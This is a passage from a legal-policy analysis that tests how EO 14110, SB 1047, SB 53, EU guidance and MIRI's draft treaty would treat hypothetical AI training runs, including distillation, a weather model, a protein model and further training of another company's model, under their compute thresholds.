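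The teacher's outputs are clearly synthetic data if the teacher generates new text. If it only supplies predictions for text that people wrote, the company could argue that they are not, although the Commission's general rule counts all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities. Even if no presumption applied, the model would be forbidden if it matched the most advanced models in capability.

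On the most natural reading, "trained using" refers only to the student's own training, so the three American prohibitions permit the run. Even if the teacher's forward passes counted, the total would exceed 10^26 operations only if the teacher were more than 57 times the student's size. SB 1047's fine-tuning clause does not apply, because the student has its own weights and is not an adjusted copy of the teacher. MIRI's draft forbids the run whether or not the teacher's compute counts, because the student's own training uses 5 × 10^24 operations, five times the draft's limit.

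### Run 5: the weather model

SB 1047 applies to "an artificial intelligence model", whatever the model does, and this weather model costs $281 million to train. SB 53 applies only to foundation models, so it does not cover the weather model, which has neither "a broad data set" nor "generality of output".

One of the Commission's examples of a narrow model is a weather model trained with 10^24 operations. This one used 200 times as many, but the result is the same because the example depends on the model's narrow range of tasks.

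EO 14110 refers to both "any model" and "potential dual-use foundation models", which are trained on "broad data". If the second phrase limits the order to models trained on broad data, the weather model is permitted. The order's clause on biological models is a good argument against that reading. Models trained mainly on DNA or protein sequences have hardly been trained on broad data, so the clause would cover almost nothing if the limit applied.

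MIRI's draft forbids the run unless the technical body grants an exception. Weather forecasting could qualify for one if the body's director considers it safe.

### Run 6: the protein model

Only EO 14110 forbids this run outright, because it sets a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained on "primarily biological sequence data". The run's compute is one twentieth of the EU's threshold and far below the Californian ones.

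But the order's reporting duty for models applies only to "companies". The adjacent clause, on computing clusters, also covers "individuals, or other organizations", so the narrower wording looks deliberate. The run takes about 350,000 H100-hours and costs $700,000, which some universities could afford. A ban that used the order's wording and its low threshold would forbid a company to train this model but would probably let a university train an identical one.

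Under MIRI's draft, the run needs the inspectors' approval because it falls between 10^22 and 10^24 operations. The technical body can create a presumption of approval for medical technology, which would probably help a laboratory developing medicines.

### Run 7: someone else's model

Training the finished model takes 1.1 × 10^26 operations in total, and the running count passes 10^26 halfway through the reinforcement learning. The second company performs only 2 × 10^25 of the total.

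EO 14110's threshold covers a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of who performed them. The second company is developing such a model, so under the better reading its run is forbidden. The company could argue that only its own computation should count.

Under SB 53's counting rule, the resulting model is a frontier model, but the law covers neither company because neither "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power.

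The EU has a similar combination. The Commission counts the compute used to produce inherited weights, which puts the model at 11 times the threshold. But the second company adds only 22 per cent to the original compute, which is below the one-third mark for becoming a provider. Whether it becomes one is disputed, because that mark is only indicative and the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model.

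Under SB 1047, the original model is not "a covered model" because it used fewer than 10^26 operations, and the added training is also below the 3 × 10^25 threshold. The general clause does not clearly apply either, because the bill defines a developer as someone who performs a model's initial training. But the bill's definition of a "person" includes a "group of persons acting in concert", so a court could treat the two companies as one developer with a total of 1.1 × 10^26 operations if they had planned the work together. SB 53's definitions contain no such wording.

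MIRI's draft forbids the run because the run's 2 × 10^25 operations are 200 times its limit for post-training. The draft is the only one of the eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* with a strict limit on post-training.
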